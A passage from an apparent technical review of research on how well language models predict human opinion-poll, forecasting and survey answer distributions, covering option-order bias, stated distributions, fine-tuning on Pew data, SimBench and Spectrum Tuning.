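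Over longer periods, professional forecasters still had a small lead. The blog extrapolates a Metaculus trend line for general-purpose models and adds nine months of progress, Metaculus's estimate of the gain from the surrounding research program. This puts the best systems at about 31 points in July 2026, against 36 for the top professionals, with parity perhaps six months later. The calculation depends on the extrapolation and on an estimate that was itself about nine months old. The blog concludes that the best people and the best systems are too close to rank, with the systems perhaps slightly better in finance and people slightly better elsewhere. Some of its evidence is company founders' accounts of their own profits, which is weaker than the tournament results.

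It is unclear how far the trend can continue. The blog quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error comes from chance in the events. In the notation above, this error is the term q(1 − q), which no forecaster can reduce without better information. Research software that reads hundreds of sources in minutes may supply some of that information, and future tournaments will show how much it improves forecasts.

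## Reproducing the answers to opinion polls

Reproducing a poll requires matching the whole distribution of answers to a question rather than a single outcome, as in forecasting. A model can rank the most popular answer first and still be far from the public's distribution. Unlike conversation transcripts, polls record many people's answers to the same question, along with who those people are. Early results suggested that post-training makes models worse at reproducing these distributions. Later work found that base models often score well because they spread their answers almost evenly across the options, and that post-trained models contain more information about opinion than their token probabilities suggest.

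### Whose opinions a model matches

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA, a test of 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, privacy and health. The questions come from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center conducted on its American Trends Panel, a standing panel of US adults. Because Pew records respondents' demographics, the researchers could calculate the answers of 60 demographic groups as well as those of the whole panel.

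"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, with between 350 million and 178 billion parameters. Each prompt contained one question with lettered options. The token probabilities of the letters, rescaled to sum to 1, served as the model's opinion distribution. The researchers excluded the option to refuse from this distribution and compared refusals separately.

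Many poll answers form a scale, and total variation distance ignores the order of the options on it. Suppose everyone says that easy access to guns contributes "a great deal" to gun violence. A model that puts all its probability on "a fair amount" and a model that puts it all on "not at all" both have a total variation distance of 1. Santurkar and colleagues therefore number the options and use the Wasserstein distance, which counts how much probability has to move and how many steps it has to travel. It is 1 for "a fair amount" and 3 for "not at all". They convert the distance W into a score between 0 and 1,

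alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1),

where N is the number of options. In the example, the two models score 0.67 and 0. A model's representativeness is its average alignment with the whole panel when the prompt contains only the question.

All 60 groups were closer to the national answers than any model was. The comparison favors the groups, since their own answers are part of the national figures, but the models' gap was large. Most models agreed with the public about as well as Democrats agree with Republicans on climate change. Some models trained on human feedback did worse than base models. For example, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored below the older base model davinci. Post-training may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a later base model.

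All the base models best matched people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Roman Catholics, while OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer to liberal, wealthy, well-educated and mostly non-religious people. Santurkar and colleagues note that these traits resemble those of the workers who rated responses for InstructGPT, OpenAI's first widely used feedback-trained model, who were mostly young and had college degrees. AI21's feedback-trained model still resembled the base models, so training on human feedback does not always cause this shift. No model represented people over 65, the widowed or frequent churchgoers well.

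Narrowing was clearest in text-davinci-003, which typically gave more than 99% of its probability to one option. To find out which political group's opinions these answers matched, the researchers used a temperature to sharpen each group's distribution of answers until nearly all of it was on the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, the model's answers were close to the sharpened distributions for liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rate above 99%. A test that checked only the most popular answer would have rated the model highly representative of Democrats, although Democrats disagree with each other far more than the model's probabilities imply.

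Most models matched a group's answers only modestly better when told which group to answer for, even with the best of three kinds of prompt for each question. The researchers tested an earlier survey question with the group as its answer, a short self-description, and an instruction to answer as a member of the group, using 500 contentious questions and 22 groups. Models still matched the groups they had matched poorly before less well than the others.

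### The order of the options

A model may choose a poll answer for its letter or position rather than its meaning. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested 43 models for this, using 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. The questions cover facts about the respondent, such as sex, education, health insurance and income, and about 3.2 million people answered them.

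The spread of the models' answers varied far too little from question to question. Americans divide almost evenly when asked their sex, but nearly all answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. The entropy of a base model's answers was about the same on both questions. It depended mainly on the model's size, with larger models giving more evenly spread answers.

The cause was mostly a preference for the letter A. To measure it, the researchers asked each question with the options in every possible order (or up to 5,000 orders when there were more than six options), keeping the letters in alphabetical order. A model that responded only to meaning would choose each letter equally often. All the models chose A too often or too seldom, and the bias was about as strong in post-trained models as in base models.

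Averaging over the orders removes this bias. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues illustrate the adjustment with the question about giving birth, where a model gives A a probability of about 80% whether A stands for "yes" or for "no". The average is close to an even split, although nearly everyone answers "no". After adjustment, every base model, large or small, gave nearly uniform answers to every question.

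Post-trained models departed from a uniform distribution of answers more often than base models did, but this did not reliably make them more accurate. Their answers were still generally more spread out than those in the census, and post-training clearly reduced the divergence from the census only in models of roughly 70 billion parameters or more. GPT-4 came closest to the census of all 43 models, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

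A post-trained model can be confident each time it answers a poll question even if its answers are evenly spread after adjustment. For example, if a model gives 99% to whichever option is labeled A, its answers even out only when they are averaged over different option orders. Someone who asks the question once, in one order, still gets a confident answer.

### How a uniform model can look representative

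Alignment scores rank some groups above others even when a model gives every option the same probability and so contains no information about anyone's opinions. For example, on a question with four ordered options, one group might answer 30/30/20/20 and another 60/25/10/5. The table shows each group's alignment with a model that gives every option 25% and with a model that always picks the first option.

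| Group's answers | Uniform model | Model that always picks the first option |
|---|---|---|
| 30/30/20/20 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| 60/25/10/5 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The uniform model appears to represent the divided group, and the confident model the group with a clear majority, even though neither model has any information that distinguishes the groups.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in real data from the US census. Across states, the models looked most similar to the populations whose answers had the highest entropy, both before and after adjusting for order. They got the same result on OpinionQA and on international surveys with about 2,300 questions and 60 national populations. In the Pew polls, the answers of people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics are the closest to uniform within their categories, while those of people over 65 and the widowed are among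 the furthest. Santurkar and colleagues had found that base models represent the first set of groups best and the second worst.

The original finding was therefore repeatable, and Santurkar and colleagues checked that their results held when they reordered the options. But a model with no information about opinion would produce the same ranking, so the finding does not show that low-income or religious people wrote more of the training data.

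Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift toward liberal and educated groups that Santurkar and colleagues observed after feedback training could also be an artifact of letter and order effects, but this is less certain. Three large post-trained Llama models departed from the trend linking entropy and alignment on the Pew polls before the adjustment but followed it afterward. This evidence is indirect because the reported shift concerns OpenAI's models.

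The census test's prompt, with a question, lettered options and the word "Answer:", looks like an exam. The right answer in an exam can be under any letter, so a base model may be predicting an exam key instead of a respondent's answers. Small models may also be unable to connect a letter with its option. A model whose answers are uniform may therefore still have information about people that this way of asking doesn't retrieve.

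### Stating a distribution

The test by Meister and colleagues, introduced in the first section, compared several ways of getting a distribution of answers from the same post-trained model. It used 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, 100 from a collection of international surveys, and a new set in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The table gives the average total variation distance from human answers, where lower is better. Guessing a uniform distribution scores 0.363.

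| Model | Stated distribution | 30 answers in one response | Token probabilities | Token probabilities after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

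All five stated distributions were more accurate than the uniform guess, while all three sets of token probabilities were less accurate. Researchers who looked only at Llama 3 70B's token probabilities would conclude that it predicts opinion worse than a uniform guess, but its stated percentages have about half the error of its token probabilities.

Temperature scaling can flatten a distribution that is too extreme, but it cannot change the order of the options, as the worked example in the section on reward training showed. It halved GPT-4's error, which means that GPT-4's token probabilities mostly ranked the options sensibly but were too extreme. It barely helped Llama 3 70B, so Llama's token probabilities evidently ranked many answers wrongly, perhaps because of a letter bias. Yet the percentages that the same Llama model stated were nearly as accurate as GPT-4's.

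Part of the gap in error between stating a distribution and writing out 30 answers comes from chance. Thirty draws from the exact human distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average, since 30 answers cannot reproduce most percentages exactly. For simulated surveys, which usually need individual answers, Meister and colleagues recommend asking the model for percentages and drawing the answers with a random number generator.

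To judge the models' stated distributions, the researchers also asked crowd workers to estimate how each group had answered. On OpinionQA and the book ratings, the workers had an average error of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4 and 0.225 for Llama 3 70B. People are poor at guessing the views of the other political party, so outperforming the workers is only weak evidence that a model could replace a poll.

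The models' estimates could also be stereotyped. When Meister and colleagues described the respondents only as Democrats, the models predicted that 13% would be very unlikely to read a given book and 25% would be very likely to. The actual figures were 33% and 12%. Giving the models the real answers to five similar questions reduced the error substantially. Across the whole test, such examples helped every model except GPT-3.5.

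### Asking for means and spreads

A model can also describe a distribution by its mean and standard deviation. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two sets of moral questions. In the first, 727 Americans rated 144 scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to +4 (extremely moral). The second had 38 questions on family and gender roles from a survey in 32 countries. The survey organization published those data in August 2025, after the training cutoffs of both models tested on them, so the models cannot have memorized the results.

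The researchers compared five methods. In the first, they asked the model for a single rating many times and counted the answers. In the second, they asked for the share of people in each response category, as Meister and colleagues did. In the third, they asked for the mean and standard deviation and drew answers from a normal curve with those values, cut off at the ends of the scale. In the fourth, they also asked about skewness, kurtosis and whether the distribution had two peaks. The fifth was a hybrid that averaged the stated shares with the normal curve.

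A mean and a standard deviation work well when opinions cluster around one view, but they can badly misrepresent a polarized public. Suppose half of the respondents answer −4 and the other half +4, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 4. A normal curve with these values, cut off at −4 and +4 and rounded to whole ratings, puts only about 9% of its probability on the two ratings that people gave. Stating the share of respondents who give each rating avoids this problem, and the prompt that asks about two peaks partly fixes it.

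Dillion and colleagues report that asking models for standard deviations and shares recovered the range of human responses better than common strategies such as repeated sampling. The models were also fairly good at predicting which questions people would disagree on, but poor at estimating the error in their own predictions.

Some apparent failures also come from flawed questions. Schröder and colleagues had earlier found that models handled small changes of wording poorly, but some of their reworded scenarios made little sense, including one in which somebody rescues a tree from an injured kitten. Dillion and colleagues had people rate how confusing the scenarios were, and found that models matched human judgments better on the clear ones.

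### Fine-tuning on survey data

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained a model on poll results instead of asking it better questions. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 training questions from Pew polls that OpinionQA had not used. For each question, it gives the distribution of answers in each of 22 demographic groups defined by region, education, sex, race, income, religion and politics.

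Each training prompt states the group, for example by giving "South" as the answer to a question about where the respondent lives, and then asks the survey question. The training minimizes the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's probabilities for the answer letters. This is the same kind of objective as in pretraining, except that the data represent a known population. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

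They tested the models on 500 contentious OpinionQA questions, which come from other Pew polls, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and each group's answers, averaged over groups and questions, before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | OpinionQA, before | OpinionQA, after | General Social Survey, before | General Social Survey, after |
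|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-7B, post-trained | 0.308 | 0.109 | 0.383 | 0.148 |
| Llama-2-13B, base | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B, base | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Uniform answers | 0.178 | | 0.208 | |
| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | | 0.033 | |

The last row gives a floor, which is how much a poll's results would change if one drew a new sample from the same respondents.

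Before fine-tuning, the post-trained Llama-2-7B was far worse than its base model, because it gave a very high probability to one letter, such as A. But the base model was hardly better than a uniform guess, at 0.173 against 0.178. It beat the post-trained model by so much almost entirely because it was less confident, as one would expect from the work on option order. Larger and newer base models contained some usable information, and Llama-3-70B scored 0.138.

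On new Pew questions, fine-tuning removed nearly all of the difference in distance between the matched base and post-trained models, reducing it from 0.135 to 0.003. On the General Social Survey, it removed about 85% of the difference, from 0.177 to 0.027, leaving the post-trained model's distance about a fifth larger than the base model's. These results come from one pair of small models from 2023. Suh and colleagues used base models for their main experiments, citing earlier work that also found they performed better.

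The form of the training target mattered a great deal. Llama-2-7B trained only on each group's most popular answer had a distance of 0.163 on OpinionQA, little better than before training. A model that learns only the most popular answer to each question is overconfident, like text-davinci-003, even if it picks that answer correctly.

More training data helped, with diminishing returns. A quarter of the training questions gave 72% to 78% of the improvement from the full set. Extrapolating the trend, the researchers estimate that 25 times as much data would bring Mistral-7B from 0.096 to about 0.07, which is still more than twice the floor.

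### New groups

The fine-tuned models also predicted the answers of groups that were not in the training data. Suh and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B closed an average of 46.7% of the gap between the original model's error and the human floor for the 22 groups in the training data, and 43.1% for groups outside it. The improvement was smallest for people of "other" race (27.5%) and Orthodox Christians (29.8%).

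A fine-tuned model may have a smaller error for a new group only because its answers have moved closer to those of Americans in general, and not because it responds to the group's label. To test this, the researchers checked whether a prediction made for one group fit that group better than it fit others. Among humans, the closer two groups are in education, the more similar their answers. The base model's predictions did not show this pattern, whichever group the prompt named. The fine-tuned model's predictions did, although its training data included only two of the six levels of education.

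Some of this could be interpolation, since the training data covered people without a high school diploma and college graduates, and the three other education levels fall between them. The results for age are harder to explain that way. The training data had no age groups, yet the fine-tuned model's predictions varied with age in much the same way as real people's answers. The model must have learned how opinions vary with age mostly during pretraining, although the base model's answers had not shown this when it was prompted directly.

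### Whether post-training destroys knowledge of opinion

These results suggest that post-training doesn't erase much of what a model has learned about public opinion, even though post-trained models have poor token probabilities. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B state distributions that are more accurate than both their own token probabilities and human guesses. After fine-tuning, the base and post-trained versions of Llama-2-7B were almost equally accurate on new Pew questions. If post-training had erased this knowledge, the stated distributions should have been poor too, and the post-trained Llama-2-7B should have stayed well behind its base model.

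The evidence does not rule out a partial loss of knowledge, however. Meister and colleagues tested no base models, so nobody knows whether the base version of Llama 3 70B contained more than its post-trained version can state. Fine-tuning also teaches new facts along with the answer format, so two models trained on thousands of Pew questions could perform equally well on other Pew questions because both had learned how Americans answer Pew polls. A difference remained on the General Social Survey, where this training helps less. Post-training may have removed some of the model's knowledge, or the post-trained model may simply have been harder to retrain.

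The base models' information was also hard to extract. Suh and colleagues gave their base models five similar questions with the real answer shares and asked for a distribution in the same format. This did worse than reading token probabilities on OpinionQA for all four base models, by margins from 0.005 for Llama-2-13B to 0.028 for Llama-3-70B. They suspect that the prompt format was partly at fault. In Meister and colleagues' test, post-trained models did much better when they stated a distribution than when their token probabilities were read. Base and post-trained models therefore seem to need different methods to extract their information, and a comparison that uses only token probabilities will favor the base model.

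This differs from the result for ordinary text, where Li and colleagues found that post-trained models still predicted human text worse after further training on that kind of text. Predicting the next word of a document requires much finer detail than dividing probability among four answers, so post-training could lastingly impair the prediction of wording but have little effect on the prediction of opinions. No study has tested both kinds of prediction on the same matched pairs.

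### Adding a small sample of real answers

A researcher who has polled a few hundred people can use their answers to correct a model, but the model is useful only if it improves on reporting those answers as they are. Huang, Li and Shao (2026) argue in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* that earlier studies largely omitted this comparison.

One study used 20 questions from each of five public surveys from Europe, China and other parts of the world. For each question, it drew a random sample of respondents for training and tried to predict the results of the full survey. The subgroups were combinations of five or six traits, such as age, sex and political position, so many had very few people in the sample.

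The researchers compared the raw sample with four uses of a language model. The first was to ask the model without further training. The second, supervised correction, leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small separate model to map its answers to the observed ones. The third was to fine-tune the language model on the answer shares, as Suh and colleagues had done. The fourth was their own method, which also trains on the differences between groups. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance over the five surveys, on a different scale from the SubPOP results, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable.

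| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sample, no language model | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Language model without training | 0.808 | 0.942 | 0.951 |
| Supervised correction | 0.127 | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Fine-tuning on answer shares | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.139 |
| Training on shifts between groups | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.113 |

Without training, the models were six to seven times as far from the truth as the small sample, and the larger Qwen model was no better than the smaller one. Supervised correction removed nearly all of this error, but it improved on the raw sample by only about 5% with the Qwen models and did worse than the sample with Llama. Fine-tuning on the shares improved on the sample by 10% to 12% with the Qwen models. Both methods mostly teach a model to reproduce the sample, including its errors. They came closer to the truth than the sample in only about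 half to three-fifths of subgroups.

The new method assumes that a model may be wrong about how many people like sports cars but right that young people like them more than the middle-aged do. It first fine-tunes the model on the sample in the ordinary way. It then takes pairs of subgroups that differ in one trait, such as living in a town or in the country, and estimates how that trait shifts the answers. It does this by ranking each subgroup's answers from highest to lowest and comparing those at the same rank. Pooling these differences over all pairs that differ in the same trait gives a steadier estimate than any one small subgroup could. Finally, the method trains the model so that the distribution for a small subgroup equals that of the larger subgroup it is paired with, plus the estimated shift.

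With this step, predictions were more accurate than the raw sample in 94% to 99% of subgroups. Huang and colleagues estimate that a researcher could reach the same accuracy with 53% to 69% fewer respondents. The advantage was marginal when the sample was large. On questions and countries outside the training data, where no sample was available, the average distance for Qwen3-4B was 0.106 without training, 0.075 after fine-tuning on the shares, and 0.065 with this method. The method helped more with new questions than with new populations, presumably because a trait that shifts opinion in one country may not shift it the same way in another.

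The method treats the traits as independent, so living in a rural area changes an older person's answers as much as a younger person's. The researchers concede that real traits are correlated, though the method still worked on their data. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the language model. Statisticians have long used ordinary regression models to improve estimates for small subgroups by pooling data across similar ones, but the comparison includes no method that does this without a language model.

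## SimBench: twenty sets of human answers in one test

Most of the polling studies tested a few models on one or two collections of questions, and their scores are on different scales. Hu and colleagues built SimBench to compare many models on many kinds of human answers with a single score, and published it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The best predictors in SimBench are all post-trained, which seems to contradict much of the evidence so far, but their advantage depends on how much people disagree and on how researchers read the models' predictions.

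### The questions and the score

SimBench combines 20 datasets of answers from people in more than 130 countries. Several are opinion surveys, such as OpinionQA and Afrobarometer, a survey of African countries. In others, people chose between two gambling machines, resolved moral dilemmas, rated jokes, or answered general knowledge questions. For every question, SimBench includes the share of people who chose each option.

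The main part has 7,167 test cases, with at most 500 from any dataset. In each case, the model receives a short description of the participants (for example, that they are paid online workers in the United States) and predicts how the group as a whole answered. Another 6,343 cases concern demographic groups, which a later section covers. The overall score averages the two parts. The 45 models tested range from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

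If P is the human distribution, Q the model's prediction and U a uniform guess, the score is

S = 100 · (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)),

where TVD is total variation distance. A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. Suppose people split 70/30, so the uniform guess is off by 0.20. A model that predicts 60/40 is off by 0.10 and scores 50. A model that predicts 95/5 is off by 0.25 and scores −25, even though it has the right majority.

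This formula divides by zero when people split evenly. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the uniform guess's average distance over the whole dataset, so a uniform guess scores 0 on average but not on each question. If the average distance is 0.25, a uniform guess scores 100 where people split 50/50 and −80 where they split 95/5.

### Which models score best

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.80, followed by GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, both at about 34.5. The top 16 models were all post-trained, and the best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.90. The newest models tested date from spring 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems. They are also weak evidence about the effect of post-training, because the base versions of the leading commercial models are not public. The 13 matched pairs are better evidence of that effect.

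| Pair | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.34 | 27.61 | +14.27 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.21 | 16.56 | +15.35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.27 | 23.76 | +11.49 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 15.90 | 18.32 | +2.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.53 | 18.33 | +12.80 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.92 | 20.75 | +8.83 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 13.83 | 9.59 | −4.24 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.66 | 18.62 | +10.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.12 | −0.15 | −4.27 |
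| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.75 | 6.36 | −2.39 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.56 | −21.36 | −23.92 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.65 | −1.91 | −1.26 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.84 | −12.04 | −20.88 |

Post-training raised the score in seven pairs and lowered it in six, and the average gain was only 1.5 points. It raised the score in every pair with at least 14 billion parameters and lowered it in every pair with 8 billion or fewer. Ten of the 45 models did worse than a uniform guess, and seven of those were post-trained.

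The OLMo-2 family also has published checkpoints from intermediate stages. Instruction tuning lowered the score at all three sizes, most of all at 13B, where it fell from 13.83 to −20.54. DPO then raised the 13B score to 9.42 and the 32B score from 11.28 to 19.80, above that of the 32B base model. At 7B, DPO lowered the score further. Preference training therefore did not consistently worsen predictions here, although one might expect it to from the theory of reward training.

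Reasoning for longer did not clearly help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.46 with up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning, slightly less than without reasoning, and o4-mini improved by about one point with longer reasoning. Hu and colleagues suggest that deliberation makes a model's predictions too rational, since people often answer by rules of thumb.

Scores also varied widely by dataset. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 78.0 on people's ratings of the safety of chatbot conversations and 67.2 on OpinionQA, but 5.5 on the gambling choices and −38.2 on the larger set of moral dilemmas. The five best models all scored below zero on a questionnaire about Machiavellian attitudes and on the joke ratings. Hu and colleagues attribute the poor results on such subjects to alignment training, which may make it harder for a model to represent views that an assistant should not hold. This is plausible, but the breakdown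 covers only post-trained models, and GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, where the other four scored between 25 and 29.

Noise in the human data probably lowers the gambling scores too. Each gamble has only about 17 human answers on average. If 70% of people would choose one machine, the share in a sample of 17 would differ from 70% by about 9 points on average, so even a model that predicted exactly 70% would score around 55.

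### Where people agree and where they divide

The main finding is about how the effect of post-training changes with human disagreement. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by normalized entropy, the entropy of the human answers divided by its maximum for that number of options. It is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people divide evenly among the options. They grouped the questions by this measure and calculated how much the score changed from base to post-trained model in the 13 pairs.

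On questions where people nearly all agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss beyond that. For a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76/24, so post-training tended to help when more than about three-quarters of people agreed and to hurt when they were more divided.

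The correlation of −0.942 between disagreement and the gain is calculated from averages over groups of questions, which hide most of the variation. A regression on about 208,000 individual predictions explains only 17% of the variation in total variation distance. In that regression, moving from complete agreement to an even split lowers a base model's distance by 0.245 and raises a post-trained model's by 0.100. The table applies the coefficients to questions from Afrobarometer.

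| Pair | Everyone agrees: base | Everyone agrees: post-trained | Even split: base | Even split: post-trained | Entropy at which the two tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

The gain from post-training on questions where people agree is several times larger than the loss on questions that split them evenly. Whether post-training helps on a whole test therefore depends partly on how many of its questions are divisive. A benchmark of contentious questions, such as the 500 that Suh and colleagues took from OpinionQA, will favor base models more than a general benchmark will.

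Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by the two directions of KL divergence described in the section on reward training. Only the direction used in pretraining penalizes omissions heavily. Both directions have the same exact optimum, so this explanation depends on training falling short of it. The explanation also applies most directly to the probabilities of a model's own responses, whereas the post-trained models in SimBench estimated percentages for a group of people.

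A simpler explanation accounts for much of the same pattern. As with the opinion polls, even a uniform guess comes close to the human answers when people are divided. On a question with two options, a uniform guess and a model that always puts 100% on the most popular answer are equally far from the human answers when the majority is 75%, which is an entropy of 0.81. The measured gain disappears at almost exactly this entropy. Base models' better scores on divided questions are therefore weak evidence that they can tell which questions divide people. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that the spread of base models' survey answers hardly varied with the question.

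### A gain from following instructions and a loss of entropy

Hu and colleagues used mediation analysis to separate the benefits of post-training from its harms. This method splits an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, here the entropy of the model's predictions, and a part that does not. Their two regressions control for the dataset, the model family and the entropy of the human answers.

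One regression estimates that post-training lowers the normalized entropy of a model's predictions by 0.11. The other predicts the SimBench score from post-training and prediction entropy together. With post-training held constant, raising the entropy from 0 to 1 is associated with a gain of 15.60 points. Multiplying the two unrounded estimates gives the effect of post-training through entropy, which is −1.74 points. The remaining effect is +6.46 points, so the total is +4.72.

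Hu and colleagues attribute the +6.46 mainly to the models following instructions and taking on the described persona. The regression cannot confirm this, because the figure includes every effect of post-training that does not pass through entropy. That would include the effects of newer training data and of the change in how the researchers obtained the predictions. The analysis also assumes that extra entropy has the same effect on every question, although the earlier results imply that it helps on questions where people disagree and hurts on those where they agree. The −1.74 is therefore an average over this particular mix of questions.

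The total also depends on which models enter the analysis. It is about three times the average gain of 1.5 points over the 13 pairs. The table for the earlier regression on distances omits the post-trained versions of the two smallest Qwen models and the whole OLMo-2-7B pair, which lost the most. If the mediation analysis used the same models, it would make post-training look better than the full table does.

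### How far the readout decides the ranking

The researchers used token probabilities for base models and verbalized distributions for post-trained models, so the two models in each pair differ in how their predictions were obtained as well as in training. When the researchers tried both methods on the post-trained models, the verbalized distribution scored higher in all 13 pairs, for the reasons given in the section on opinion polls.

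The choice therefore greatly affects the ranking. Sixteen post-trained models lead the table when the score measures their estimates of how a group would answer. If it had measured the answers they give when sampled one at a time, many would have scored worse than a uniform guess.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on seven datasets, mostly of human answers, using the same readout for both versions. It calculated the probability each model gave to each permitted answer, rescaled these to sum to 1, and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the true distribution. The post-trained model was further from the true distribution in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on a set of random draws from an urn.

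Both studies tested Gemma-3-12B. In SimBench, post-training raised its score by 11 points. Sorensen and colleagues found that post-training nearly tripled its divergence, from 0.094 to 0.270, on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international survey questions also included in SimBench. The datasets and measures differ, but the difference in readout is the most likely reason for the opposite conclusions.

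The researchers used commercial services for the post-trained models but ran the base models themselves at reduced numerical precision, with 4 bits per parameter for the 70B models and 8 bits for smaller ones. In a check on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the total variation distance was 0.262 at full precision, 0.266 at 8 bits and 0.272 at 4 bits, so 8-bit precision lowered the score by about one point and 4-bit by about three. If base models lose a similar amount, that is too little to fully explain either the 15-point gain in the Llama-3.1-70B pair or the 2.4-point gain in the OLMo-2-32B pair.

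### Post-training that keeps the range of answers

If post-training narrows predictions because it rewards one good answer, training on varied human answers might avoid the problem. Spectrum Tuning does this with more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinions, subjective ratings, poems and random numbers. Each training example describes a task, then gives a series of answers from one source, often a single person, in random order.

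The model learns to predict each answer from the description and the answers before it, with the ordinary log loss. For the first answer it has only the description, so its best prediction gives each possible answer a probability that matches how often people would give it. For later answers, it can also use the person's earlier ones to narrow its predictions. The loss is computed only on the answers. Training makes a single pass through the data, because repeated passes would teach the model to memorize individual answers and become overconfident.

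They started from the base version of each model and tested on sources outside the training data. The table gives the divergence (lower is better) from the human answers on GlobalOpinionQA and on the book ratings that Meister and colleagues collected.

| Model | Survey questions: base | Post-trained | Spectrum-tuned | Book ratings: base | Post-trained | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
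| Gemma-3-12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 | 0.063 | 0.328 | 0.051 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.344 | 0.070 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 | 0.061 | 0.247 | 0.046 |

Across the 21 comparisons, Spectrum Tuning improved on the base model in ten, matched it in ten and did worse in one. Most of its advantage over ordinary post-trained models comes from preserving what the base model already did well. Sorensen and colleagues believe their method is the first to improve on base models on unseen datasets of this kind. Suh and colleagues also improved base models on the General Social Survey by fine-tuning them on Pew polls, though over a narrower range of tasks.

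Their experiments on the method bear on whether ordinary post-training destroys information. The post-trained models had an average divergence of 0.228 before Spectrum Tuning and 0.069 after it, the same as the base models given Spectrum Tuning. Evidently, the new training could either recover the information or replace it. The choice of data also mattered. Training in the same format on questions with a single correct answer gave a divergence of 0.111, worse than the untouched base models at 0.083, while training on an equally small set of varied answers gave 0.086.

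Spectrum-tuned models also combine variety with some ability to follow a description. In one test, models produced 100 outputs for each of 22 tasks with many valid answers. When the prompt contained only a description, base models averaged 5.8 distinct valid answers because most of their outputs were invalid, and ordinary post-trained models averaged 11.7 because they repeated themselves. Spectrum-tuned models averaged 36.7. When the prompt also included three examples, base models nearly caught up, averaging 44.2 compared with 49.2 for spectrum-tuned models.

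Spectrum-tuned models were weaker assistants than ordinary post-trained models. They generally did worse on general tests of ability, scoring about as well as base models, and often missed exact requirements, such as a reply in five words. Nobody has yet shown that one set of weights can be both a leading assistant and a predictor that spreads probability well across possible answers, and the researchers consider it possible that the two goals conflict.

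Specialized training on human choices had a similar effect in SimBench. Centaur, the Llama-3.1-70B model trained on psychology experiments, scored 8.54 by token probabilities, compared with 1.21 for its base model and 16.56 for the ordinary post-trained version. Like a base model, it did better on questions where people disagreed more. Hu and colleagues propose combining the strengths of both kinds of training, for instance by averaging the weights of different versions of a model.

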